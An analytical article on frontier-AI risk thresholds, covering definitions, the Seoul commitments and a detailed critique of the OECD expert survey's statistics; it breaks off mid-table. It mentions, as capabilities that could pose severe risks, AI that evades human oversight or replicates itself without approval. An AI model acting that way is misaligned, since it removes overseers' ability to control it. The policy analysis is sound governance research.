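# Surveys, Delphi studies and public consultations on risk thresholds for frontier AI

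## What is a risk threshold, and how can people be asked where it should fall?

A risk threshold is a limit, chosen in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm may be before somebody has to act. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and ships have used such limits for decades. Since 2023, researchers and governments have been trying to work out whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, needs similar limits. They have done so partly by asking people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, surveyed experts and invited comments from the public. Research institutes ran their own surveys and workshops, and regulators invited comments on draft thresholds.

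How much danger a society should accept from a technology depends partly on facts and partly on values. Measurement can't settle the question of values, which is a reason to ask people where the threshold should fall.

### Four types of threshold

In this field, a threshold is a predefined point above which additional mitigations become necessary. Mitigations are measures that lower risk, such as filters on a model's output, restrictions on who may use it, or stronger security against theft. The OECD's expert survey, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), distinguishes four types of threshold by what each measures.

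A **risk threshold** specifies a probability and a severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template, with X and Y left blank, in which an AI system may add no more than Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals will use it to do economic damage of X.

A **capability threshold** specifies a model capability and, in the OECD survey's definition, the mitigations that would be adequate for a model with that capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set capability thresholds in its 2025 policy for AI that helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI that carries out AI research on its own. The company no longer considered its existing safeguards sufficient beyond those thresholds. It did not explain how it chose them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis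 and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the company's admission that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

In the OECD survey, a **red line** is a capability that is unacceptable whatever mitigations are in place. Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines in March 2024 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One ruled out AI systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves unless people expressly approve and take part.

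A **training compute threshold** is a cutoff for the number of computing operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on the model's provider.

Koessler and colleagues treat training compute as a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for risk. Training compute is easy to measure and can be forecast before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate. They therefore propose using training compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capabilities to trigger additional mitigations. Risk would be the ideal basis for decisions if it could be estimated reliably.

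Not everyone uses these terms this way. OpenAI has used "risk thresholds" to mean capability thresholds, as defined above. The OECD similarly announced its public consultation under the title "risk thresholds" but also asked about training compute. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has used "red lines" for points where development would be unacceptably dangerous *without* adequate mitigation. That is nearly the opposite of the term's meaning in the OECD survey, so two people who both favour red lines may favour different things.

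### From an acceptable risk to a capability

Koessler and colleagues describe how a risk threshold could produce a capability threshold, in three steps.

1. Someone decides what level of risk is acceptable for a given type of harm, for example deaths from biological attacks.
2. Analysts build a risk model, also called a threat model, which maps the paths from a model's capabilities to that harm. In the biological case a group has to conceive a weapon, develop it and deploy it, and an AI system might help at any of these stages.
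3. The analysts use the risk model to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer adds mitigations. That capability becomes the threshold.

As an invented example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a biological attack with mass casualties. Suppose also that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. The yearly probability is then about 10 × 0.0001, or 0.1%. It may rise to 0.2%, so the model may at most double each group's chance of success. The capability threshold is the level of capability at which the model's help would double that chance. Evaluators can look for signs that a model has reached this level by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than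 without it.

If there are a hundred groups instead of ten, the starting probability is about 1%, the limit allows 1.1%, and the model may raise each group's chance by only a tenth. The capability threshold is then far stricter, even though the regulator tolerates the same amount of added risk.

Koessler and colleagues also point out that the inputs are split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on how many malicious actors there are and what they are capable of. The paper criticises how companies were setting capability thresholds in 2024. They mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because other factors may prevent the harm.

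A company could also skip the last step and compare the estimated risk of a particular release directly with the limit. Most other industries use risk thresholds this way. For AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. As long as risk estimates remain unreliable, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

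### A numerical threshold, and why AI has no equivalent

Aviation provides an example of a complete risk threshold. In a 1988 document, the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote that the probability of failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. This threshold combines a severity (the loss of safe flight and landing), a probability (10⁻⁹) and a unit of exposure (one hour in the air). A fleet that flew 100 million hours a year exactly at the limit would suffer one such failure every ten years on average.

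Aviation can use a number this small because it has records. Maritime regulators turned to aviation to derive a benchmark for how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, partly because aviation has good statistics.

Koessler and colleagues found few past incidents in frontier AI to learn from, so risk estimates have to rest on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The harms that worry people most are rare and very large, and such harms are hard to estimate in any field. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. More incident reports would help, but they would soon be out of date, because a new AI model may do things that its predecessor could not, whereas an airliner design stays in service for decades.

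The unit of exposure is also hard to choose. A year is the obvious choice for a company, but a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with an AI system's help, and that harm would fall outside the period measured. For a danger that already exists, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would count only the risk that AI adds, but it is unclear whether the baseline should be a world without current AI systems or one in which competitors' systems are already available. If each company includes its competitors' future systems in the baseline, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

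Even good data would not determine where the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of rules for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Across industries and countries, the acceptable probability ranged from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion, a factor of 100,000. Regulators have generally set these limits by copying other industries, by looking at the risks people already accept in activities like driving, or, more rarely, by weighing costs against benefits. None of these methods transfers easily to AI.

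### Why the question became urgent in May 2024

Until 2024, a company could choose not to set a risk threshold. Sixteen companies gave up that option when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

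Each company that had not already published a safety framework promised to do so by the next summit, due in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out a company's thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company had to explain in its framework when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". If mitigations could not keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

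So the companies had a deadline but no set level to aim for. They could define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting where a system is used. The companies were to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary, and nobody could enforce them.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union addressed risk thresholds in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government's press release that day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement's wording is weaker: the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds, and have the "ambition"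 of developing proposals before the French summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

The two texts also concern slightly different thresholds. The companies were to say when a severe risk becomes intolerable, whereas the ministers wanted to identify when a risk would become severe without mitigations. The ministers' examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks were giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They did not say how much help would be too much.

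Two months later the OECD opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which lists the Seoul pledges first among the developments that had made thresholds central to policy discussion. It also reports the complaint that existing thresholds, often a set amount of computing power, are somewhat arbitrary.

### Four ways of asking

In a **one-off survey**, many people answer the same questions once. The results can show how opinion is distributed and whether, for example, company employees differ from academics, but not who would change their mind after hearing a good counter-argument. The wording also affects the answers. Schuett and colleagues concede that their survey, by asking about thresholds at all, may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

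In a **Delphi study**, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. This can show which disagreements came from a misunderstanding and which remain after experts have exchanged reasons. Convergence does not prove that the group is right, since experts may drift towards the majority or drop out.

An **open consultation** lets anyone reply, usually in their own words. It is a good way to find arguments and objections that the organisers had not thought of. Because respondents select themselves, a count of their views is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

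An **invited workshop** gives a small group time to work through a scenario or a draft in detail, and it can show why people disagree. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes one such workshop, for which the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened experts at the French summit. However, the organisers choose the participants, and a written summary may not show how many of them supported each conclusion.

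### What a threshold should be like, who should set it, and where it should fall

Researchers can use these methods to ask three different questions. The first is what a threshold should be like, such as whether it should be a number or whether outsiders should be able to check it. The second is who should set it, such as companies, governments or a mixed panel. Respondents can answer both of these without estimating any danger.

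It is much harder to ask people where the threshold should fall. A direct question would be whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is too much, or how much help a model would have to give a would-be weapon-maker before its release should be stopped. Respondents to the OECD survey were not asked for a specific level in any of its 98 statements, although one statement is a proposal to base risk thresholds on surveys of the level of risk that experts consider acceptable.

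Deciding where a risk threshold should fall takes two judgements, which call for different respondents. The first is how much risk to accept, which involves weighing harms against benefits, deciding how far the cost of mitigations should count, and choosing how cautious to be under uncertainty. Experts have no special authority over any of these, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The second is which capability would produce that much risk, a technical matter on which most members of the public can offer little. An expert who names a capability threshold makes both judgements at once, usually without saying so. When two experts name different thresholds, they may disagree about how dangerous the model is, or they may agree on that and differ only in how much danger they are willing to accept.

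## What did the experts in the OECD survey agree on?

The experts who answered the OECD survey agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to check whether an AI system has exceeded a threshold, that governments should be able to enforce the consequences, and that several groups should help set the threshold.

### Who answered, and how

Schuett and colleagues ran the survey from mid-September to mid-October 2024. They invited 379 people by email, sent reminders and extended the deadline three times. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD.AI Network of Experts, an informal group that advises the OECD on AI policy. The other 111 were AI researchers at universities, non-profits and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

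Of those invited, 166 people (43.8%) took part. Schuett and colleagues do not say how many came from each group. The OECD (2025), summarizing a November 2024 meeting where the team presented early results, describes all 166 as members of the network. That seems unlikely, since more than a quarter of the invitations went to people outside it.

Participants read background information and definitions of key terms. They then rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a five-point scale: strongly disagree (-2), somewhat disagree (-1), neither agree nor disagree (0), somewhat agree (1) and strongly agree (2). They could also answer "I don't know", explain their reasoning in their own words, or skip any question.

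About 116 people finished the survey. (The published count of those who did not finish is 55, which brings the total to 171, so at least one count is slightly off.) Of those who described themselves, 25.9% came from academia, 24.1% from the public sector, 21.6% from the private sector and 20.7% from civil society. Men made up 64.7%. The United States was home to 31.0%, the United Kingdom to 16.4%, France to 13.8% and Canada to 5.2%, and the remaining third lived elsewhere.

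The questions about sector and country came last in the survey. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 116, so the percentages almost certainly describe only the people who finished. The sectors and countries of the 50 or so people who left early are unknown.

### How to read M

M is the average answer to a statement. It is 1 if ten people all somewhat agree, and also if five strongly agree and five are neutral. An M near zero can mean that most people had no strong view, or that half agreed and half disagreed.

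M sets a minimum on the share of people who agreed. Each answer scores at most 2, and neutral or disagreeing answers score zero or less. If *p* is the share who agreed, M is at most 2*p*, so *p* is at least M/2. When M is 1.56, at least 78% of people agreed somewhat or strongly. If M is above 1, a majority agreed. When M is 0.8, the minimum is only 40%, although the real share is probably higher. "I don't know" answers are not on the scale, so these shares apply only to people who gave an opinion.

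In the terms of reference for its expert network, the OECD (2024) defines "rough consensus" as agreement by a broad majority, at least 50% plus one, with only a minority opposed. A statement with an M above 1 meets that standard among the people who gave an opinion on it. The network's "full consensus" requires that nobody speak against a proposal, and an average is not a good way to check that.

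Small differences between averages mean little. Schuett and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was small. The largest standard deviation they report for any statement is 0.97. With that much spread, an average from 116 people would have a margin of error of about ±0.18 even if they were a random sample of experts, which they were not. The difference between a score of 1.56 and one of 1.54 therefore doesn't matter, but a gap of 0.4 deserves an explanation.

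### Outside checks and enforcement

No statement got more support than the one that thresholds should be verifiable by external actors (M = 1.56). This means that outsiders receive the information they need to check whether an AI system has exceeded a threshold. Schuett and colleagues expect this information to include details of the system, the results of risk assessments, the mitigations and the thresholds themselves. Companies have good reason to keep some mitigations secret, such as defences against hackers, so people who agree on outside verification may still disagree about who should see which information.

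Respondents preferred to have accredited third parties do the checking (M = 1.28). They also gave moderate support to state actors (0.89) and to self-assessment by companies (0.79), so many of them apparently wanted outside checks in addition to the company's own. A statement that would let "unaccredited or accredited" auditors do the checking scored lower, at 0.46. Many respondents seem to have wanted auditors to be accredited as well as independent of the company.

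Their answers about challenges make it fairly clear why they wanted outsiders involved. They agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (M = 1.54) and that AI companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold (1.44). They also agreed that thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law (1.20), the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. For example, if a company must add costly safeguards once a model passes a certain score on a test, it has an incentive to keep the score low without making the model less dangerous.

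The statement with the third-highest score was that a company should scrutinise an AI system further before deploying it if the system exceeds a risk threshold (M = 1.49). This is a mild requirement, because a company could meet it by running more tests and then releasing the system anyway. The average answer was neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment.

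The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" came next (M = 1.47). Schuett and colleagues used the term to mean that somebody should update thresholds periodically as the state of the art advances, although it normally suggests something that will last without changes. They acknowledge that it may have confused people. The statement also doesn't specify whether thresholds should be raised or lowered. A company that raises a threshold because its safeguards have improved and a regulator that lowers one because attackers have become more skilled would both be updating it.

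Enforceability ranked fifth (M = 1.46). It meant that government authorities should be able to make companies take the required action once a system exceeds a threshold. The Seoul commitments did not give governments this power.

Respondents agreed just as strongly that someone should check before deployment whether thresholds have been exceeded (also 1.46), and nearly as strongly that the checks should be repeated at regular intervals (1.41) and for every new version (1.30). Support was lower for checks after deployment (1.04) and during training (0.83), and close to neutral for checks before training (0.46). Timing matters for any threshold meant to pause development, because most of a model's development has already happened by the time it is ready for release.

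### Who should set thresholds

The most unpopular statement in the survey was that AI companies alone should set thresholds (M = -1.43). At least 71% of those with an opinion disagreed. Respondents also rejected a compromise in which companies would set thresholds alone for now and governments would eventually take over (M = -1.03). Both results go against the approach in the Seoul commitments, which had left companies to set the thresholds.

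Governments alone scored higher, but still below zero (M = -0.42). Respondents favoured a stakeholder panel that might include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (M = 1.08). Each question was answered by 126 to 128 people.

On average, respondents were neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together (M = -0.03), which is odd because both would have seats on the panel that respondents liked. Respondents may have wanted academics and civil society involved too. They may also have been reacting to the example in the statement, in which governments "set the outer bounds" and companies then set the individual thresholds. Someone who distrusts companies might object to that division of labour but not to cooperation between the two. Because the statement combined cooperation with this division of labour, respondents' views on each can't be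 separated.

When asked whose input should count, respondents rated academic and research institutions highest (M = 1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), AI companies (1.12), the people most affected by the risks (1.04) and, last, the general public (0.66). In written comments, some participants worried that the public, including those most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That concern is stronger for technical questions than for deciding how much risk to accept.

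Because the survey was about thresholds in general, its results may hide some support for Koessler and colleagues' view that regulators should define *risk* thresholds. A respondent who wanted regulators to define risk thresholds but a panel to set capability thresholds would have had no way to show this in an answer about who should set "thresholds".

None of the statements dealt with how a panel would work, either. Respondents did not say who should appoint its members, whether companies should vote or only take part in discussions, or what should happen when the panel can't agree. If decisions had to be unanimous, every company on the panel would have a veto.

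### Different harms, different thresholds

Respondents thought that there should be different risk thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (M = 1.22), and different capability thresholds for different types of capability (M = 1.06). They disagreed with having a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (M = -0.67). Separate thresholds make practical sense because a company can't use a limit on the chance of 1,000 deaths to assess a model that might help criminals steal a billion dollars, unless someone assigns a monetary value to deaths.

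The experts also supported a structure that other industries use. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable (M = 1.25), and risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable and need no further mitigation (0.91). Between the two limits, a company should keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding mitigations unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). For example, to reject a security measure that would halve the risk, the company would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just somewhat higher.

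On average, experts agreed that there should be capability thresholds (M = 1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01), and that different types of threshold should play different roles (1.13). Training compute thresholds were much more contentious, but respondents agreed that these alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20).

### What should happen when a model crosses a threshold

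Schuett and colleagues asked about several responses to a breach, and the wording of their questions allows a partial comparison between capability thresholds and red lines. Between 115 and 118 people answered.

| What the company should do | Capability threshold (M) | Red line (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Add mitigations | 1.23 | not asked |
| Pause development and deployment | 0.83, if it cannot put adequate mitigations in place | 1.27 |
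| Notify its board of directors | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Notify an independent public body | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Notify the government | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Prepare a safety case | 0.97 | not asked |

Respondents also agreed that a company should make a breach of any type of threshold public (M = 0.81), but less strongly than they agreed that it should tell its board or an outside body.

For capability thresholds, the experts favored adding mitigations, which scored 1.23, over pausing work, which scored 0.83, even though the statement about pausing applied only to a company that had no adequate mitigations available. Such modest support for pausing is surprising because the Seoul signatories had already promised to stop in much the same situation. Some hesitant respondents may have thought that a capability threshold could be too low to justify such a drastic response. Others may have doubted that anybody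 could tell whether the mitigations were adequate.

Support for pausing at a red line was much higher (M = 1.27), partly because of how the survey defined the term. Anyone who accepts that definition would find it hard to argue for continuing after a model has crossed a red line. The main disagreement is over which capabilities should count as red lines, and the survey had no statements about that.

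Respondents wanted companies to add mitigations once a model exceeds a capability threshold, but they also agreed that it is still unclear which mitigations would be adequate for which level of capability (M = 1.13). Since the survey made adequate mitigations part of a capability threshold, the experts supported thresholds that they thought nobody yet knew how to specify fully. They also agreed that the limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (M = 1.21), and that a lack of reliable methods for estimating risk does the same for risk thresholds (M = 1.23).

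Schuett and colleagues write in their summary that most participants agreed on disclosing breaches publicly and informing key stakeholders, but did not agree on other measures. Their average scores suggest broader agreement, because adding mitigations at a capability threshold and pausing at a red line both scored well above public disclosure.

### How much the sample can support

The survey's 43.8% response rate was ordinary. Wu, Zhao and Fils-Aime (2022), in *Response Rates of Online Surveys in Published Research*, found an average of 44.1% across 1,071 online surveys in education-related research. But an ordinary response rate doesn't make a sample representative, and how people came to be in this one matters more.

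Most invitations went to members of a policy network. According to the OECD, governments nominate members, as do the European Commission and four groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. OECD staff then invite more experts to fill gaps. Members are unpaid volunteers, and the OECD expects them to know about AI policy and to "work to build consensus with other stakeholders". People who see no value in international AI policy are unlikely to volunteer.

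Drawing respondents from the OECD network weakens the finding on stakeholder panels most. The network brings governments, companies, academics and civil society together to give advice, and the panel in the survey would bring together much the same groups to set thresholds. People who volunteer their time to the network were unlikely to reject such a panel. Their opposition to companies acting alone is harder to explain this way because it was so lopsided.

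The sample may also underrepresent people from the companies that build the most capable models. The 54 participants who agreed to be named include people at Google, IBM and Microsoft. None gives Anthropic or OpenAI as an affiliation, although researchers at both were invited, and the anonymous majority may include some of them. Four Microsoft employees share one entry on the list of names, which suggests that at least one response came from a team.

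Some of the people who contributed ideas to the survey also rated them. The questionnaire drew on two policy papers by partners of the project, one on risk thresholds and one on training compute. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the first, and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the second, are both named as respondents. Two people can hardly change an average across more than 100 respondents, but the field is small, and experts who read and advise each other may agree without having reached their conclusions independently.

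About 30% of the 166 participants did not finish the survey. The first question received about 160 answers per statement and the last about 113. *Characterizing individual and methodological risk factors for survey non-completion using machine learning*, a study of US military personnel, cites two large reviews of web surveys in which 12% to 17% of respondents stopped partway. A higher rate is unsurprising here, since participants had 98 statements to rate. Those who finished were presumably more interested than those who dropped out, and perhaps more sympathetic to thresholds.

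The missing answers probably did not reverse the main findings. If the 44 or so people who dropped out before the question on red lines had all been neutral, the mean score would have fallen from 1.27 to about 0.92 for a pause, and from 0.83 to about 0.60 for a pause at a capability threshold. Both scores would still show agreement, but weaker agreement.

There is some evidence that the exact figures depend on wording. Early in the survey, about 138 people rated the statement that red lines should be used to determine whether to pause development, and the mean rating was 0.93. Later, about 116 people rated the statement that companies should pause development and deployment if they cross a red line, and the mean was 1.27. For dropout alone to explain the difference, the people who left in between would have to have given the earlier statement an average rating of about -0.9, far below the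 overall mean. The change in wording probably explains part of the difference.

### Statements that few would reject

Some of the statements were easy to agree with. Respondents agreed that thresholds should be "justified", meaning based on explicit arguments for why systems beyond them would pose severe risks (M = 1.42), and that they should account for uncertainties (M = 1.38), but hardly anybody argues otherwise. The second-highest score in the survey went to the statement that conflicts of interest *can* influence the process, which a single example would make true.

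The agree/disagree format makes this worse. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, reports evidence that people tend to agree with statements presented this way. It also cites studies in which scales specific to the subject gave better measurements. With such a scale, respondents would answer "How often should a company update its thresholds?" by choosing an interval, instead of saying whether they agree that updating is good.

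As a rule of thumb, the health research paper *Measuring emotional and social wellbeing in Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander populations* questions the usefulness of any item that more than 80% of people answer the same way, because the answer is predictable. At least 78% of respondents agreed with external verification, and the real share was almost certainly higher, so this item would probably fail that test.

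That rule suits a questionnaire meant to detect differences between people. But a policymaker may find it useful to know that nearly all experts agree if some institution is doing the opposite. By that standard, the agreement on external verification is more useful than the agreement on justification, since companies could and did assess their own models. Respondents also disagreed with some statements. Of the averages that Schuett and colleagues report, seven are below zero, and the five lowest are all for statements containing "solely" or "single". The experts rejected extreme positions, but they seldom had to choose between two reasonable ones, such as a strict threshold that delays useful systems and a looser one that lets more dangerous systems through.

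Respondents moderately favoured basing risk thresholds on surveys of the risk that a diverse set of experts considers acceptable (M = 0.63), about as much as they favoured borrowing them from other industries (0.61) or weighing costs against benefits (0.59). No statement required a number, so their answers don't reveal how much risk they themselves would accept. Two people might both strongly agree that some level of risk is unacceptable, while one has in mind a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion.

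## What divided the experts in the OECD survey?

The experts disagreed most about training compute. They were also divided over whether exceeding a risk threshold should block a model's release, how many thresholds there should be, and how to decide where to set them. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool at all.

### Training compute

Schuett and colleagues ranked the statements by standard deviation, which is larger when answers are more spread out. The statement that some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute had the highest standard deviation (0.97). Its average was 0.28, while the averages for having capability thresholds, risk thresholds and red lines were all above 1.

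Respondents were more positive about particular uses of training compute thresholds. They moderately agreed that these thresholds should identify which AI systems need further scrutiny, such as tests of what a model can do (M = 0.68). They also agreed that a company whose model exceeds a threshold should carry out additional risk assessments (0.97), notify an independent public body (0.79) and notify the government (0.65).

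The wording probably explains much of why the experts were lukewarm about having a threshold but keener on what should happen when a model exceeds it. The statements about consequences all began with "if", and people who oppose training compute thresholds can still think that, if a government adopts one, exceeding it should lead to a risk assessment. The score of 0.68 for choosing systems to scrutinise is probably better evidence of support.

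Respondents agreed that training compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). People who want training compute as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues do, would accept this, and so would people who want no training compute thresholds at all.

Researchers outside the survey are divided too. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three camps. Some researchers want training compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and some would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

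Part of the difficulty is that technical progress can make a fixed compute threshold either too low or too high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs use 64 times as much compute after three years, and a threshold that only a few models exceed today may soon cover many that are no longer at the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends training compute thresholds as objective and useful for early intervention, but acknowledges that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a highly capable model. Regulators might therefore need to lower the threshold, since a dangerous model could otherwise stay below it. The paper argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly.

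The survey's respondents had no clear answer on how to set a threshold's numerical value. On average, they were close to neutral (M = 0.31) on using scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model's performance improves with more data and compute.

### How to decide where a threshold falls

Respondents rated four ways of setting a risk threshold. Three were effectively tied: surveying experts about the risk they consider acceptable (M = 0.63), adapting limits from other industries (0.61) and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). Respondents rated each method separately, so the tie could mean either that most respondents would accept any of the three or that each method had its own supporters.

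A regulator would still have to choose, because the methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster but would also speed up medical research. A cost-benefit analysis might favour releasing it, while a limit copied from a cautious industry might rule it out. Respondents also agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (M = 0.82). This doesn't quite contradict their moderate support for borrowing such limits, because the statement about borrowing was about limits that had first been adapted to AI.

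The fourth method was to use people's "revealed preferences", meaning the risks they seem to accept in common activities such as driving. The average answer was -0.02. One likely objection is that drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas a person who dies in an attack that an AI model made easier may never have used the model. Everyday accidents also kill a few people at a time, so people's tolerance for them may be a poor guide to how they would view a small chance of a catastrophe.

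Respondents supported using threat models to set capability thresholds (M = 1.05) more strongly than using studies of human uplift (0.61) or risk thresholds (0.54). Koessler and colleagues had proposed starting from a risk threshold and combining it with threat models. Respondents may have preferred threat models because they can work out how a model might help someone build a weapon without first agreeing on how many deaths are acceptable. But a threat model alone doesn't determine how much help is too much. Respondents also agreed that capability thresholds are hard to set because experts lack agreed threat models for many risks (1.06).

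### How many thresholds, and should they be numbers?

The five statements with the most "I don't know" answers were all about the number of thresholds or tiers. On average, respondents disagreed with having a single training compute threshold (mean score -0.53) and were close to neutral on having at least two tiers (0.24), though 13.7% answered "I don't know" on the latter. For risk thresholds, the mean score was 0.02 for two tiers and 0.50 for more than two. Support was stronger for several tiers of capability thresholds (0.90).

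The shares of people who didn't know are probably higher than the published percentages. Those percentages seem to be out of 161 people, the largest number who answered any statement, but only 114 to 120 people rated each statement about the number of thresholds. If so, 22 people, or about 19% of those who answered, said they didn't know whether there should be at least two tiers of training compute thresholds.

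The answers on risk tiers are hard to reconcile. Respondents supported both an upper and a lower limit on risk, which together make two tiers, but were neutral on average about a statement that proposed "two tiers of risk thresholds, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks". Some may have taken this to mean *only* two tiers. Others may have wanted separate limits for deaths and for economic damage, each counted as a tier. In written comments, several participants said that the best number of tiers depends on context.

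Respondents were most often neutral about the statement that thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative, meaning numbers or ranges of numbers. Almost a third (32.2%) neither agreed nor disagreed, and the average response was 0.62.

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a literature review, reports that people may choose the neutral midpoint of a scale because they have no opinion, want to finish quickly, don't like giving a negative answer or find the question unclear. The midpoint also lets people express real neutrality about a new topic. The statement in the OECD survey covered all thresholds at once. A training compute threshold has to be a number, but a red line against a model copying itself can be written in words, so people who want numbers for some thresholds but not for others could reasonably have chosen the middle.

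### Should exceeding a risk threshold block a release?

Respondents rated the statement that, because methods of estimating risk are still unreliable, "exceeding risk thresholds should not be part of a strict decision rule". Agreeing meant opposing strict rules, such as one that bars a company from deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold. The average rating was 0.00, on one of the most consequential statements in the survey.

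Schuett and colleagues write that participants "did not express a strong opinion" on this, but an average of zero can't establish that. If 100 experts all answer "neither agree nor disagree", each scores 0 and the mean is 0. If 50 strongly agree (scoring 2) and 50 strongly disagree (scoring -2), the mean is also 0. A regulator could adopt either policy without much objection from the first group, but in the second group either policy would have 50 strong opponents.

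*An album is a story*, a study of track order on music albums, had the same problem with its survey, so it counted how many participants agreed, disagreed or were neutral instead of relying on the average.

The published chart of the OECD survey's responses divides the answers to each statement into agreement, disagreement, neutrality and "I don't know", but it shows them as bars without printed percentages. (It also puts the answers on strict rules under the wrong heading, "Who should verify whether AI systems exceed any thresholds?") Two shorter rankings list the five statements with the most neutral answers and the five with the most "I don't know" answers. The statement on strict rules is in neither, so its shares can be no higher than those of the fifth-placed statements, which were 21.7% neutral and 8.7% "I don't know". If these percentages are out of 161, at most 35 people were neutral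 about strict rules and at most 14 didn't know, so at least 68 of the 117 people who rated the statement, or 58%, agreed or disagreed with it.

So the experts were divided, with the two sides roughly balanced. Their views were probably mild, because the statement is also missing from the five statements with the largest standard deviations. If many people had chosen "strongly agree" and many others "strongly disagree", it should have been near the top of that list.

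Most respondents accepted that risk estimates are unreliable, but that can be an argument for or against strict rules. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. A strict rule would block a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 5,000, although the true risk might be only 1 in 50,000. An opponent of strict rules would want people to use judgement here. A supporter could reply that estimates will always be uncertain, so a company that wants to release a model will always have an excuse, and respondents had agreed that companies may play down risks.

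The statement also combined a conclusion with a reason for it. People who oppose strict rules because they want benefits to count too, and not because risk estimates are unreliable, may have disagreed with it, so disagreement does not always mean support for a strict rule. Respondents clearly wanted risk thresholds to *inform* deployment decisions (M = 1.22). Koessler and colleagues, who include the survey's lead author, recommend going no further than that for now, but the experts were divided over whether to go further.

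Respondents also disagreed about pausing development, for similar reasons. They gave only modest support to using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause (M = 0.50), and this statement had the second-largest standard deviation in the survey (0.958). They gave more support to pausing when a company has no adequate mitigations (M = 0.83). This condition matters because a company may be able to make a capable model safe enough to continue.

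Respondents also disagreed about whether AI companies should be primarily responsible for identifying and implementing adequate mitigations (M = 0.48, SD = 0.919). They supported giving companies incentives to develop better mitigations much more strongly (M = 1.20).

### Did the private sector see things differently?

Schuett and colleagues compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else and reported five differences.

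| Statement | Private sector (M) | Others (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Use training compute thresholds to identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models | -0.417 | 0.515 |
| Notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
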